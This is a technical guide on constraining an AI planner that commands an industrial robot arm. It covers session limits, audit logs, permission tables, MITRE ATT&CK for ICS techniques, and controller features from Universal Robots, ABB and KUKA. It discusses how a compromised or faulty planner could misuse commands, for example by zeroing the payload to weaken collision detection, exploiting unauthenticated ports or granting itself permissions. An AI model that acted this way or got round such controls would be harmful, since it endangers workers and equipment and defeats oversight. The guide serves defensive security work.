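Ending the session may not stop the robot, since the controller may finish a skill call it has already received. The planner's software may also reconnect a second later. A useful "disconnect planner" button would block new commands, disable the planner's account and leave the arm in a state the integrator has chosen, such as stationary with the gripper closed. The safety controller would still handle emergency stops.

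CR 2.7 requires a limit on the number of sessions that any one user can hold open on each interface. It applies from SL 3, and CENELEC justifies it as protection against a user who exhausts the component's resources. For a planner, a limit of one session also prevents two copies with the same identity from commanding one arm at the same time, so the limit is worth adopting even in an SL 2 cell. It needs a short session timeout, because a planner that crashes and restarts may otherwise be locked out by its old session.

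Some planners start sub-agents, which are copies of a model that each handle part of a task. One might study the camera image while another works out the order of the picks. If they share the planner's credential, the log can't show which one sent a command. If each has its own identity, the session limit in CR 2.7 applies to each separately, so five sub-agents limited to one session each can hold five sessions in total. The owner then also needs to limit the total.

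In a cell with a single arm, sub-agents should have no connection to the robot. They can return results to the planner, which sends every command through its one session. In larger systems where sub-agents need access, each should receive only part of the planner's permissions, for a limited time. ASD's ACSC recommends that any delegation an agent starts without approval have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom, because operators may not otherwise see chains of delegation.

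### Recording what the planner did

Under CR 2.8, each audit record must contain a time, a source, a category, a type, an event identifier and a result. The source may be a device, so a record that names only the industrial PC fits the wording.

The requirement also covers only certain kinds of event. A refused command should count as unauthorized access, and "write parameter" as a configuration change. A successful "pick part" fits only the general category "control system events", and a supplier could reasonably decide that it isn't relevant to security. The integrator should still log every successful command, because an investigator will want those most after a collision.

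A source field also doesn't prove which program took an action. CR 2.12 RE 1, which requires a component to determine whether a given software process took an action, applies only at SL 4. If the arm drives a part into the fixture, the planner's supplier may argue that another program on the PC sent the move, and with a shared account nobody can show otherwise.

The SL 4 acceptance criterion only requires the component to identify each user who takes a particular action. A cell with a unique planner certificate and a complete command log nearly meets it. For stronger evidence, the planner can sign each command with its private key, in line with advice from ASD's ACSC to require signatures on authorized commands.

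The fields below go beyond the standard.

| Extra field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Operator account 14 | Separates the person's request from the planner's choices |
| Planner instance | Certificate number and process ID | Distinguishes the production planner from a trial copy |
| Model version and settings | Version name and a fingerprint of the standing instructions | Shows whether an update came before the fault |
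| Prompt and other inputs | Typed request and camera image | Reveals planted text or a misread image |
| Plan identifier and step | Plan 218, step 7 | Collects all the commands of one job |
| Decision | Allowed, under rule set 5 | Shows which permissions applied at the time |

The model version needs its own field in the log because the planner's certificate identifies its installation and does not change when somebody replaces the model. The supplier of a remotely hosted model may replace it without telling anyone at the plant. The log also needs to include each command with its parameters. ASD's ACSC points out that an agent can act differently on identical prompts, so the prompts alone are not enough to reconstruct events.

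Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions want records to distinguish human intent from agent execution. The coalitions were writing about online commerce, but a robot cell needs the same distinction. If an operator asks for brackets and the planner sets the robot to full speed, the log needs to record the request and the speed setting separately because different people are responsible for them.

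The cell's software should write the command log, and the planner should have no write access to it, in line with advice from ASD's ACSC to isolate agents from logs. The planner's own software has to supply the prompt and the plan, so an investigator should treat those records as less reliable than the command log. The plan identifier links them to the command log even if the clocks disagree, which matters because CENELEC's draft requires synchronization with an external time source only from SL 2.

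The volume of log data depends on how the planner commands the robot. One skill call every five seconds produces 17,280 records a day, or about 3.5 MB at 200 bytes each. A planner that streams a target position every 10 milliseconds produces 8.64 million records a day, or about 1.7 GB. For streamed motion, it may be enough to keep the full stream for a few days and a summary for longer.

CENELEC warns that an attacker may destroy evidence by flooding a log that overwrites its oldest entries. A planner stuck in a retry loop would do the same by accident, so the cell should copy its records to another machine as it writes them. Below SL 3, a component doesn't have to be able to warn that its log storage is nearly full, but the warning is useful in any cell with a planner.

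The owner may want the cell to refuse the planner's commands while logging is down. CR 2.9 and CR 2.10 protect essential functions when a log fills up or fails. Refusing the commands is compatible with both requirements if operators can keep the equipment available by running it without the planner.

### Agent identity work outside IEC 62443

The six agencies' guidance is mainly about IT systems, and some of its advice needs adapting for a factory. For example, it recommends that a central service verify identity and authorization for every request. If that service runs elsewhere in the plant, a network fault stops the robot, so the cell should keep a copy of the rules and check requests locally. Two other recommendations apply more directly: owners should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and they should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. To follow the second,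 an owner must decide whether moving 3 kg parts at speed is low-risk, which depends heavily on what the planner may command.

NIST is working on the same problem but has not extended the work to industrial systems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for public comment on questions that a robot integrator would recognize, including how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict the agent's actions. Its possible use cases are office work, security analysis and software development. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and the project to demonstrate working solutions was still at the planning stage, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk listed for 10 November.

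## Deciding which commands and parameters the planner may use

Once the planner has its own certificate, the cell's software can tie permissions to that certificate. IEC 62443 does not list suitable permissions, so the owner and the integrator have to choose them.

The integrator can first list every command and writable parameter and state the planner's task, then grant only what the task needs, refuse everything else by default, and switch off unused services. Basing permissions on what might be useful, rather than on what the task needs, gives the planner far too many, because almost any command could be useful to a general planner.

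### Listing what the robot will accept

The list has to cover everything the robot accepts, including commands the planner has never sent. MITRE's *MID-079*, an entry in an American research organization's catalogue of protections for embedded devices, makes the supplier partly responsible for this. The supplier should document every function code or message type that a device accepts, including functions that can change its configuration.

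The evidence that CENELEC's draft amendment to part 4-2 recommends for CR 7.7 (least functionality) can serve as a template. For each interface, function, port, protocol and service, the supplier describes its use, the assets it exposes, the information it exchanges, its default state, the reason for that default, and whether an authorized user can switch it on and off. An integrator can ask the supplier for this list and add a column for the physical effect of each command.

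The extra column is worth adding because commands that look similar can have different physical consequences. "Read payload" and "set payload" may be next to each other in a robot's manual, but only "set payload" can make the arm hit something harder. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of cloud-based control, argues that roles should be based on physical consequences. In one of its examples, a controller engineer may upload a new control policy but not approve its deployment.

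Some commands also give access to many parameters. In the example cell, "write parameter" can change any of 400 controller parameters, from the display language to the collision detection threshold, so granting it would grant 400 permissions. If the planner ever needs to adjust the grip force, the integrator should add a command that writes only that parameter.

### Stating the task

For the example cell, the task statement could read: "Move parts of the requested type from the bin to the fixture, up to the requested number, set aside any part that the pick skill cannot handle, and stop." For each command on the list, the integrator then checks which words of the statement, if any, require it. Nothing in the statement requires changing the gripper, calibrating the camera or teaching the cell a new part. A vaguer statement, such as "run the cell", would justify all 24 commands.

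The statement should include routine faults, such as brackets tangling or the pick skill lifting two at once. If the task covers only clean picks, the planner will soon get stuck, and somebody will probably give it much wider permissions in a hurry.

### The permission table

Of the 24 commands, 8 read the state of the cell, 7 perform the task, 6 change the configuration, and 3 concern safety settings and administration. The planner gets all 15 commands that read state or perform the task, and only the 7 task commands among them change anything.

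| Group | Command | Planner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read state | Read arm position | Yes | It must know where the arm is before moving it |
| Read state | Read gripper state | Yes | Shows whether the arm is holding a part |
| Read state | Read fixture state | Yes | Shows whether the fixture is free |
| Read state | Read bin image | Yes | Its only view of the parts |
| Read state | Read job count | Yes | It must stop at the requested number |
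| Read state | Read operating mode | Yes | Shows when the controller will refuse motion |
| Read state | Read active alarms | Yes | Lets it report a fault instead of retrying |
| Read state | Read tool and payload settings | Yes | Lets it report a mismatch that it cannot correct |
| Perform task | Pick part | Yes | The core of the task |
| Perform task | Place part | Yes | The core of the task |
| Perform task | Operate fixture clamp | Yes | The fixture must hold each part and release it |
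| Perform task | Open gripper | Yes | Releases tangled parts that it has set aside |
| Perform task | Close gripper | Yes | Grips tangled parts that the pick skill rejects |
| Perform task | Move arm to position | Yes | Carries tangled parts out of the way |
| Perform task | Stop | Yes | The task ends with it, and so do many faults |
| Change configuration | Set tool centre point | No | A wrong value shifts every later move |
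| Change configuration | Set payload | No | A wrong value upsets collision detection |
| Change configuration | Set fixture coordinates | No | They change only when a technician moves the fixture |
| Change configuration | Write parameter | No | It reaches 400 parameters, and the task needs none |
| Change configuration | Load program | No | It could replace the tested skills |
| Change configuration | Change operating mode | No | A person selects the mode |
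| Safety and administration | Change safety limits | No | It could loosen the arm's speed and workspace limits |
| Safety and administration | Manage accounts | No | The planner could give itself the other permissions |
| Safety and administration | Restart controller | No | It can interrupt a move, and technicians can restart at the cabinet |

"Change safety limits" applies to limits inside the robot controller, not to the laser scanner's settings on the separate safety controller.

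"Move arm to position" is the hardest command to justify allowing. The planner needs it only for tangled parts, perhaps a few times an hour, yet it allows far more movements than all the skills combined. A new skill called "set part aside", with a fixed path and drop point, would handle tangled parts instead. The integrator could then deny the planner "move arm to position", and probably the separate gripper commands as well. An engineer would need some days to write and test the skill. Until it is ready, "move arm to position" needs limits on its target positions and speed.

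Commands that read state are much easier to decide on. Leander, Čaušević and colleagues observe in *Access Control Enforcement Architectures for Dynamic Manufacturing Systems* that industrial systems quite commonly let most parties read data but restrict writes and method calls until somebody needs them. Manditereza (2026) recommends the same pattern for AI in *Securing agentic AI in OT authentication and authorization for factory agents*, a blog post for a company that sells message-routing software. In the post's example, a maintenance agent reads vibration, temperature, power and production data from a whole line but may write only to its own findings and a list of work requests.

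Letting the planner read data still carries some risk. An attacker who controls the planner can use the state of the cell to time a command to do the most harm, and camera images may show a customer's unreleased product. If the planner runs in a remote data centre, the owner also has to decide whether the images may leave the factory.

### Refusing by default and switching off the rest

Refusing by default means the cell's software refuses any command the table does not grant, including commands added after the integrator wrote the table. If a software update adds a 25th command, "run maintenance sequence", a cell that grants only the fifteen listed commands will refuse it, whereas a cell that blocks only the nine refused commands would let the planner use it from the day of the update.

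Manditereza explicitly refuses machine commands in addition to setting grants. In the product the post describes, a refusal overrides a grant, so these commands stay blocked if someone later makes a mistake, such as granting the planner "all commands" while tracing a fault. The integrator of the example cell could do the same for the nine refused commands.

A command that the cell refuses to the planner remains available to other users. SR 7.7, the system requirement on least functionality, goes further by requiring the integrator to restrict functions that nobody needs. It belongs to FR 7 on resource availability, so an engineer who reads only the use control clauses will miss it. At component level, the draft's CR 7.7 requires a way to restrict unnecessary interfaces, functions, ports, protocols and services. It applies from SL 1 and has no enhancements.

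This starting level is useful for a planner because an SL 1 system does not have to check a program's permissions, but a program cannot use a command that has been removed. The draft's acceptance criterion for CR 7.7 also doesn't mention any type of user, so it avoids the problem with CR 2.1 RE 1, whose criterion covers only people.

MITRE's *Disable or Remove Feature or Program* (2019), which MITRE maps to SR 7.7 and CR 7.7, gives examples that also apply to a robot cell. Owners should disable remote shutdown commands they do not need, close unused ports, remove tools that can run malicious scripts, and enable a vendor's remote access only when required. In the example cell, the integrator can switch off "restart controller" for everyone, because technicians can restart the controller at its cabinet. The integrator should also close the file transfer service and the direct command port used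 for commissioning, since either could let the planner bypass the table.

The six configuration commands can't be disabled permanently. Technicians need "set payload" whenever they fit a new gripper, and under CR 7.7 in the draft, necessity depends on the component's intended use, not on the planner's task. MITRE's *MID-016* acknowledges that many functions an attacker could abuse are necessary for a device's core operation or management. A reasonable compromise is to disable the six commands during production and let a technician enable them for maintenance. Then, even if the permission table contains a mistake, the planner can't change the configuration during production.

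### Parameters that look harmless

Setting the payload is less obviously dangerous than changing safety limits. The payload is the mass that the controller assumes the arm is carrying, often together with the position of its centre of gravity. The controller uses these values to calculate how much torque each joint should need for a movement.

Many robot arms also use that calculation to detect collisions. The controller compares the calculated torque with the torque measured, usually from the motor current, and stops the arm when the difference exceeds a threshold. A wrong payload value changes the calculated torque and therefore the force the arm can exert before it stops.

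Suppose the arm holds a 3 kg part 0.8 m from its shoulder joint, and the controller stops the arm when the measured and expected torques at that joint differ by 30 newton metres (Nm). If the payload is set correctly, the difference is close to zero until the arm touches something. If the arm comes down on the fixture, the fixture takes some of the weight, and the arm stops when it presses with about 38 newtons (30 ÷ 0.8).

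Suppose someone has set the payload to zero. The part adds 3 × 9.81 × 0.8, or about 24 Nm, that the controller does not account for. When the arm presses down, the contact force has to cancel those 24 Nm and then produce 30 Nm in the other direction before the arm stops. The arm therefore presses with about 67 newtons, nearly 80 percent more than with the correct payload setting.

Only 6 Nm of margin is left in the other direction, so a quick lift may cause a false stop. A technician who sees several false stops in a shift may raise the threshold, which makes real collisions worse.

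It is better for the cell's software to set the payload whenever the gripper's sensor detects a part, whichever command closed the gripper. The planner then doesn't need permission to set the payload, even though the value has to change twice in every cycle. If the planner had that permission and set the payload to zero while the gripper held a part, a range check would not catch the error, because zero is the correct value whenever the gripper is empty.

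The tool centre point is the point on the gripper that the controller steers to a commanded position. If someone enters it 40 mm too short, the fingertips end up 40 mm beyond every target, and "pick part" drives them into the bottom of the bin. A check on the commanded positions would not catch this, because they all look normal. A wrong tool centre point can also make a speed limit ineffective. If a wrist turns at 90 degrees per second, a fingertip 20 cm from its axis moves at about 0.3 metres per second, but the controller calculates a speed of zero if the tool centre point is set on the axis. Similarly, an error in the fixture coordinates shifts every placement by the same amount.

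Attackers already use parameters in this way. MITRE's *Modify Parameter* (2020) lists Stuxnet, the malware that changed the maximum frequency of motor drives, and INCONTROLLER, which can modify parameters on servo drives connected to Omron controllers. Attackers who targeted American water utilities in 2026 changed the network addresses of controllers reachable from the internet, a setting that few people would call dangerous. MITRE's entry has no robot examples, so an integrator has to look in the robot's manual for parameters such as payload and tool centre point.

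### Checking the table against known attacks

The permission table can still have gaps, because the person who writes it usually thinks about what each command is for and not how it could go wrong. The integrator can look for these gaps by checking the table against ATT&CK for ICS, MITRE's catalogue of techniques that attackers use against industrial control systems. All its entries describe an adversary, but a planner can produce the same effects by mistake, so the integrator can ignore the attacker's motive and consider only the action.

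| Technique | Where it appears in the example cell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized command message (T1692.001) | The seven task commands | Granted, so the table alone cannot prevent misuse |
| Modify parameter (T0836) | Tool centre point, payload, fixture coordinates, "write parameter", safety limits | Refused |
| Change operating mode (T0858) | "Change operating mode" | Refused |
| Program download (T0843) | "Load program" | Refused |
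| Device restart/shutdown (T0816) | "Restart controller" | Switched off |
| Change credential (T0892) | "Manage accounts" | Refused |
| Modify alarm settings (T0838) | Alarm thresholds, through "write parameter" | Refused with that command |
| Activate firmware update mode (T0800) | None of the 24; the controller's maintenance port | Port closed to the PC |
| Scripting (T0853) | Script console of the commissioning tool | Blocked for the planner's account |

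The check finds three items missing from the list of 24 commands: the alarm thresholds, the maintenance port and the script console. A planner that can start programs on the industrial PC could also send unauthorized commands through the commissioning tool, and the cell would check them against the tool's permissions instead of the planner's. MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026) reports that the group CyberAv3ngers did much the same in 2026, using the manufacturers' own programming software to send unauthorized commands to controllers. The integrator should block the planner's account from running the commissioning tool or move the tool to another computer.

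Operating modes are on the list because they control access to other functions. MITRE's *Change Operating Mode* (2020) explains that many controllers accept a new program only in a particular mode, and that the Triton malware needed its target in program mode before it could insert its code. A planner that is refused "load program" but granted "change operating mode" could still remove one barrier to loading a program by another route.

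An assessor who begins with SR 2.1 may overlook the most relevant attack technique, unauthorized command messages. MITRE maps *Authorization Enforcement* (2020) to SR 2.1 and CR 2.1. This protection recommends limiting each user to the programming-interface calls that user requires, much as the permission table does. It covers changes to modes, parameters, programs and alarms, but not unauthorized command messages. For those, MITRE recommends allowlisting commands on the network, authenticating messages and having the receiving device verify each command before acting on it.

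MITRE's definition of an unauthorized command message includes one sent when its preconditions have not been met. "Open gripper" fits this definition when the arm is halfway to the fixture with a 3 kg part, even if the planner has permission to open the gripper. A permission check based only on the user and the command will let it through.

Assessors using older checklists should look for T0855, the number MITRE used for *Unauthorized Command Message* (2020) until the current entry appeared in April 2026.

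### Fixed roles or permissions for each job step

The permission table is a fixed role, so the planner has the same 15 permissions whether or not it has a job to do. A stricter system would give it each permission only while the job needs it. Björn Leander, a security engineer at the automation company ABB, has studied this idea with Čaušević and other colleagues at Mälardalen University in Sweden. Their paper, *Towards an ideal Access Control Strategy for Industry 4.0 Manufacturing Systems*, compares five access control strategies in a simulated chemical plant. In the case below, an attacker controls a device that takes part in the production job and tries to switch on a reactor's heater.

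| Who gets access | Equivalent in the example cell | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the network | The cell at handover | 100% |
| Anyone with valid credentials | A planner with a certificate but no permission table | 100% |
| Members of a group | The fixed role | 100% |
| Devices in a running job, for that job's operations | Permissions that last for one job | 58% |
| The same, but only during the relevant step | Permissions that last for one step | 19% |

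These percentages mostly reflect the simulation's timetable. A job ran for about 130 seconds and the plant then waited for about 90, so a job was running 59 percent of the time, which is almost exactly the success rate for permissions tied to a job. Leander and colleagues describe the numbers as indicative and valid only for that recipe and schedule. The benefit for other recipes and schedules can be estimated the same way, by working out how long each permission stays open.

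The group strategy also did better than its row in the table shows, because it stopped every attack from outside the group. Permissions tied to a job likewise stopped every attack from a device outside that job.

If the example cell runs jobs all day, permissions that last for one job are active nearly all the time and add very little protection. Permissions that last for one step add more. If a cycle takes 15 seconds, with 5 each for picking, placing and clamping, a command that belongs to one of these steps is available for a third of the time. More importantly, the cell can refuse the command when it would do damage. For example, "open gripper" could be available only when the arm is at the fixture or at the place for rejected parts. Unlike the fixed role, this would prevent the planner from dropping a part on the way.

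The difficulty is deciding which step the job has reached. In the simulation, the orchestrator, which issues a production job's commands, also announced each new step. Leander and colleagues admit that this seems less secure, since the permissions are meant to limit the orchestrator, and suggest monitoring the announcements for suspicious behaviour. They also note that none of the five strategies protects against a badly written job.

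Both problems are worse with an AI planner because it writes the job as well as carrying it out. If the cell derived permissions from the planner's own plan, the planner could get permission to use "open gripper" at any moment by adding a step for it. An engineer therefore has to define the steps, and the cell's software has to work out the current one from sensors on the arm, gripper and clamp. The planner may request the next step, but a request alone should not advance the job.

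Writing such rules by hand for every product would take a lot of work. In *A Recipe-based Algorithm for Access Control in Modular Automation Systems*, Leander, Čaušević and Hansson propose generating them from the production recipe, a chart of steps and the operations in each. Their program goes through the chart and creates a permission for each operation. The plant activates these permissions when production starts and withdraws them when it ends. A robot cell with a fixed sequence could use this method directly. A cell run by a planner has no recipe, but an engineer could draw one general chart of picking, placing and clamping to use for every job.

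In a later study of enforcement architectures, Leander and colleagues favour splitting these decisions between a central authorization service and the individual controllers. The service issues short-lived tokens for permissions that change, and each controller keeps the fixed ones. The token lifetime is a compromise, because a long one leaves outdated permissions in force and a short one increases network load.

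*An Authorization Service supporting Dynamic Access Control in Manufacturing Systems* (Radonjić, Bašić and colleagues) describes such a service, built for a simulated ice cream factory, with permissions tied to the active step. Issuing a token took about 11 milliseconds with the factory's six controllers. With 300 simulated servers, it took about 13 milliseconds in the simplest version and up to 189 in versions that compressed the tokens. The delay hardly matters when a step lasts five seconds, but a planner that streams a position every 10 milliseconds would need one token for the whole movement rather than one per position.

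The example cell doesn't need a central service because all commands pass through one piece of software on one PC. The integrator can keep the fixed role and add conditions to the two commands whose timing matters most, "open gripper" and "operate fixture clamp". SR 2.1 RE 1 does not explicitly require these conditions, so the decision to add them depends more on the risk of damage to parts and equipment than on compliance.

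### When the task is open-ended

All of this assumes that somebody can state the planner's task in advance. That is easy for a fixed program but may not be for a general planner, which people buy largely so that they can ask for things nobody foresaw. An operator might type "put the bent ones in the tray" or "tidy up the bin", and the integrator cannot know beforehand which commands those requests will need.

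The usual reply is that the set of commands can be fixed even when the plan is not. A permission table lists the commands the planner may use and leaves their order open. The seven commands that change something can form 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, sequences of ten. No one can review them all, but a table with seven rows covers them. An instruction such as "Put the bent ones in the tray" then requires only a new sequence of commands that the planner already has.

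A fixed list of commands works well as long as each skill is narrow. "Place part" has a known effect wherever it appears in a plan, but the effect of "move arm to position" depends on the position, the speed and whatever the gripper is holding. If the list contains even one very general command, the planner can still use it to produce many different effects. The list also restricts only single commands, so a harmful sequence of permitted ones can still pass.

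A fixed list also means that the cell will reject some reasonable requests. If an operator asks the planner to handle a new, heavier part, a technician has to change the settings because the planner can't. Some owners will find this frustrating, especially if the supplier sold the planner as able to learn new parts by itself. But the new part needs a correct payload and a tested grip whoever sets them, and the table should prevent untested settings from being chosen in the middle of a shift.

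Temporary permissions offer some flexibility. Manditereza describes a system in which an agent requests an extra permission, a person or a set of rules checks the request, and the permission expires after, for example, 15 minutes. This suits commands that are rarely needed and have a limited effect, such as moving the arm aside so that someone can clean the camera. It suits "set payload" poorly, because a wrong value would stay in the controller after the permission expires, until somebody corrects it.

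The owner should treat a repeatedly refused command as a possible sign that the planner needs a new skill. If the log shows that the planner tried to use "write parameter" forty times in a month, an engineer can find out what it was trying to do and either write a narrow skill for it or explain in the planner's instructions why the command isn't allowed in the cell. The integrator should also remove permissions that aren't being used. If the planner hasn't used "close gripper" on its own for three months, the integrator can probably withdraw that permission.

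Some robots, such as Figure's humanoids, have no list of skills that the owner could fix in advance. For their planners, the table may have only one row for movement, "move joints", which the robot cannot work without. The owner can and should still refuse configuration and administration commands, but any limit on movement has to apply to that command's parameter values.

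## What robot controllers and robot software can enforce today

The permission table grants the planner 15 of the cell's 24 commands. A product between the planner and the motors has to block the other nine, and products differ in how selectively they can do this. Some can only open or close a whole network interface. Others can block a single command or writes to a single parameter. The most selective would block particular values, such as a speed above 250 millimetres per second.

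Two pairs of commands give the integrator a quick way to check whether a product can enforce the table. The integrator wants the planner to run tested skills but not load programs, and may later want it to set the grip force but not the payload. If the product can't allow one command in a pair while blocking the other, something else has to enforce the table.

### Universal Robots: access by network interface

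A program controls a Universal Robots arm by connecting to one of several network ports on the arm's controller. The table combines the port list in the company's *Overview of client interfaces* with the details in its *Remote Control Via TCP/IP* (2015).

| Interface | Port | What a connected program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard Server | 29999 | Send fixed text commands such as "load", "play" and "stop" |
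| Primary, secondary and real-time | 30001 to 30003 | Send URScript and read the robot's state |
| Read-only versions of the same three | 30011 to 30013 | Read the robot's state |
| Real-time data exchange (RTDE) | 30004 | Read state, write set-points and registers |
| Interpreter mode | 30020 | Add URScript statements to the running program |

URScript, the manufacturer's programming language, includes instructions for moving the arm, setting the payload and setting the tool centre point. The controller has no setting that allows some URScript instructions and blocks others. If the integrator opens a URScript port to give the planner "move arm to position", the planner can also set the payload and the tool centre point, which the table refuses. The read-only ports fit the table much better, because a planner that can reach only those can read the arm's state but cannot change anything.

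The Dashboard Server has no login. A program connects and sends a line of text, as Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server e-Series, port 29999* demonstrates with a free socket-testing tool. The company's *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment* warns that some interfaces can neither authenticate nor encrypt communication. Where a connection crosses the boundary of a trust zone, the company requires an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection with its own login. The tunnel can establish who opened the connection, but it doesn't restrict the commands sent through it.

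Without a login, the controller can only distinguish programs by network address. Universal Robots' *Securely enable external access to services on UR cobots* explains the network settings in PolyScope 5, the software on many of the company's controllers. An administrator can switch each service on or off, block ports, and accept connections from only one subnet or one computer. These settings cannot separate the planner from the commissioning tool, because both run on the same PC. Moving the tool to a second PC would not be enough, because the settings apply one address range and one set of open ports to every computer. The integrator would also need a separate firewall in front of the robot to open different ports to each computer.

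Robots delivered with PolyScope 5.17 or later start with secure settings, but an update does not change existing settings. An older robot with current software may therefore still have every port open.

The controller can also refuse commands based on whether the robot is in local or remote control. In local control, it accepts no URScript and drops connections to ports 30001 to 30003. Universal Robots' command reference, *Dashboard Server Remote Control Interface e-Series*, lists 33 commands and marks 11 of them, including "load" and "play", as available only in remote control. A planner can therefore use both "load" and "play" in remote control and neither in local control, so the robot fails the first test.

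Some of the other 22 commands are risky. "Shutdown" turns off the robot and its controller. "Set operational mode" switches between manual and automatic, disables the password that people use to switch modes, and stops them from changing the mode on the screen until a program gives up control. Universal Robots intends the command for devices such as key-card readers and warns that the device should be near the robot, but the Dashboard Server treats a command from a planner the same as one from a card reader. "Stop" requires remote control, so in local control a program can shut down the robot but can't use "stop" to end the program the robot is running.

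"AddToLog" also works in both states. Any connected program can use it to write messages into the robot's log history, so an investigator should not assume that every message there came from the controller.

The controller protects its safety settings to some extent. The "load" command fails if someone needs to confirm the safety settings in the program's installation file, so a planner can't use that command to bring in new safety limits unattended.

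An integrator can enforce much more of the table by having the robot's own program contact an outside computer instead of accepting commands from one. Universal Robots describes two ways to do this, plain sockets and remote procedure calls. An engineer writes a program that stays running on the robot, requests a skill number and a bin compartment from the cell's software, and runs the matching routine. The program ignores any number it has no routine for, and the integrator closes every port that accepts commands. This limits the planner to particular values, but the limits are in the engineer's program and need testing like any other code. Somebody also has to restart the program at the robot after each stop, unless the integrator leaves a port open for the "play" command.

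PolyScope X, the company's newer software, replaces the Dashboard Server with a web interface called the Robot API. According to ROS's *PolyScope version compatibility*, version 10.11 could load and play programs through this interface, and version 10.12 could also upload and download them. According to Universal Robots' *Resources*, a program can also set the system time. A planner able to set the time could make the controller's log hard to match with the cell's command log. PolyScope X has separate passwords for administration, operational mode and safety, which protect areas of the controller but do not give the planner its own account and permissions. From version 10.14, the web ports stay closed until an administrator opens them.

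### Two faults that PolyScope 5.25.1 fixed

Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (2026), dated 24 March, describes two faults in software versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0 that affected the settings an integrator would use to keep a planner out. Services kept running even when the settings screen showed them as disabled. The firewall still blocked these services unless somebody had opened their ports by hand. Some services also accepted remote commands while a person was controlling the robot locally with the teach pendant, the handheld control panel.

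The company had no field reports of this and rated the probability as low. It said the conditions for an accident include an open port, an outside party that moves the robot and an operator within reach. A cell with a planner may already meet the first two, since the planner sends motion commands all day.

The second fault was more serious. On 11 May, Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the Dashboard Server of PolyScope 5. Anyone who could reach the server's port could run commands on the controller's operating system without logging in. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty found the flaw, which scored 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published its own advisory, *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026), three days later. CISA had no reports of attacks using the flaw when Universal Robots wrote its advisory.

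Integrators therefore could not rely on any permission on the controller. PolyScope's passwords, service settings and local control switch are all software running on the controller's operating system, and someone who controls that system can change or bypass them. An integrator who had opened the port so that a program could send "play" had, in effect, given that program full access to the controller. Revoking the planner's credentials would not have helped, because exploiting the flaw required no credentials.

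Limits enforced outside the robot controller would have survived. The example cell's separate safety controller would still have stopped the arm, and a firewall rule blocking the planner from port 29999 would still have applied. This is a good reason not to rely on the robot controller alone to enforce the table.

Universal Robots recommends updating to 5.25.1, which fixes both faults. For owners who can't update immediately, it suggests isolating the robot from business networks, disabling the Dashboard Server if nothing uses it, and accepting connections only from trusted computers. On the versions in the March notice, disabling a service on the screen might not have stopped it, so the integrator should also check by trying to connect to port 29999 from another computer. The March notice exempts the long-term support version, but the May advisory covers every PolyScope 5 version before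 5.25.1, so owners of the long-term support version should ask the company which fix applies to them.

### ABB: accounts with grants

ABB's robot controllers have user accounts. A program can connect through Robot Web Services, a web interface, or the PC SDK, a software library for PC programs. According to ABB's *Robot Web Services*, every client of the web interface must log on as a user. The integrator can therefore give the planner and the commissioning tool separate accounts, which the Universal Robots interfaces don't allow.

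Each account on an ABB controller holds grants, which are permissions for groups of related operations. ABB's robot manual *Using the IRB 14000* explains that grants protect the controller's data, functions and commands. The manual recommends separate user groups for operators, engineers and service staff. A planner needs a fourth group of its own. ABB has separate grants for executing a program and for loading one, so its controllers pass the first test.

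The second test is harder. ABB's "modify configuration" grant covers all of the controller's configuration parameters, much like "write parameter" in the example cell. Another grant lets a user change the values of program data, which in RAPID, ABB's programming language, include the payload and the tool centre point. If an integrator gives the planner this grant so that it can write a skill number into a variable, the planner could probably write a new payload too.

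ABB lets the integrator set an access level on each input and output signal, which can block writes from remote programs. The integrator could leave one signal writable so the planner can send its skill number, and block the planner from writing to the others. However, access levels apply to types of client, not individual accounts, so a second remote program could write to the same signal.

ABB's *User Authorization system* describes functions that let a program list its user's grants, or demand a particular grant and raise an error if the user lacks it. This check is useful for showing an operator a clear message, but it would be worthless as the only limit on a planner, since a faulty or compromised planner could skip it. ABB says the system itself ultimately prevents actions the user may not perform.

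ABB Robotics' *Security guidelines* for developers recommend giving both applications and people only the permissions they need. They also tell developers to encourage users to change the default password or create separate accounts. A planner that logs on with the default account has all of that account's permissions, so restricting other accounts does little to limit it.

At least two people should have the grant for managing the authorization system itself, and the planner should never have it. In *UAS Grants*, a thread on ABB's user forum, an owner reports that no account still had the grant, and an ABB employee could only refer the owner to the local service representative.

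Newer ABB software also seems to treat gaining and giving up remote control differently. In *OmniCore RW 8.1*, another forum thread, a user testing a simulated controller reports that a remote program could drop external control but could not grant it to itself, and that turning it back on required a long press on the pendant. With this arrangement, a planner can hand the robot back to a person at any time but cannot take control itself.

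In *Enabling and Using RWS on a Real Controller*, a user found that ABB's Robot Web Services did not respond on the network for input and output devices, even though the firewall settings showed it as available there. Another participant replied that ABB blocks such interfaces on that network for security reasons. The mismatch was harmless, but like the Universal Robots fault, it shows why an integrator should test a port rather than rely on the settings screen.

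### KUKA and the first SL 2 certificate

KUKA (2026) announced on 21 July that it was the first robotics manufacturer certified to security level 2 under IEC 62443-4-2. The certification covers iiQKA.OS2, its new operating system for robots, on the KR C5 controller platform. According to *Data security and customer resilience*, Universal Robots has a certificate for part 4-1 of the same series, which covers how a company develops its products. A part 4-1 certificate doesn't establish that a controller can refuse a planner's command.

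KUKA's certificate matters for planners because, at SL 2, CR 2.1 includes RE 1, which extends enforcement to software users. An evaluator should therefore have found that an iiQKA.OS2 controller can limit what a connected program does. A buyer cannot assume this of most robot controllers. The certificate does not establish how narrow the permissions are, and its value as evidence depends on its scope and the tests behind it.

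The announcement mentions controlled access and secure communication but gives no details of interfaces, roles or permissions. Before ordering, an integrator should ask KUKA which interfaces let an outside program start a skill, and whether each outside program gets its own account or certificate. The integrator should also ask whether that account can be allowed to start a robot program but not load one, and to write one parameter but not another.

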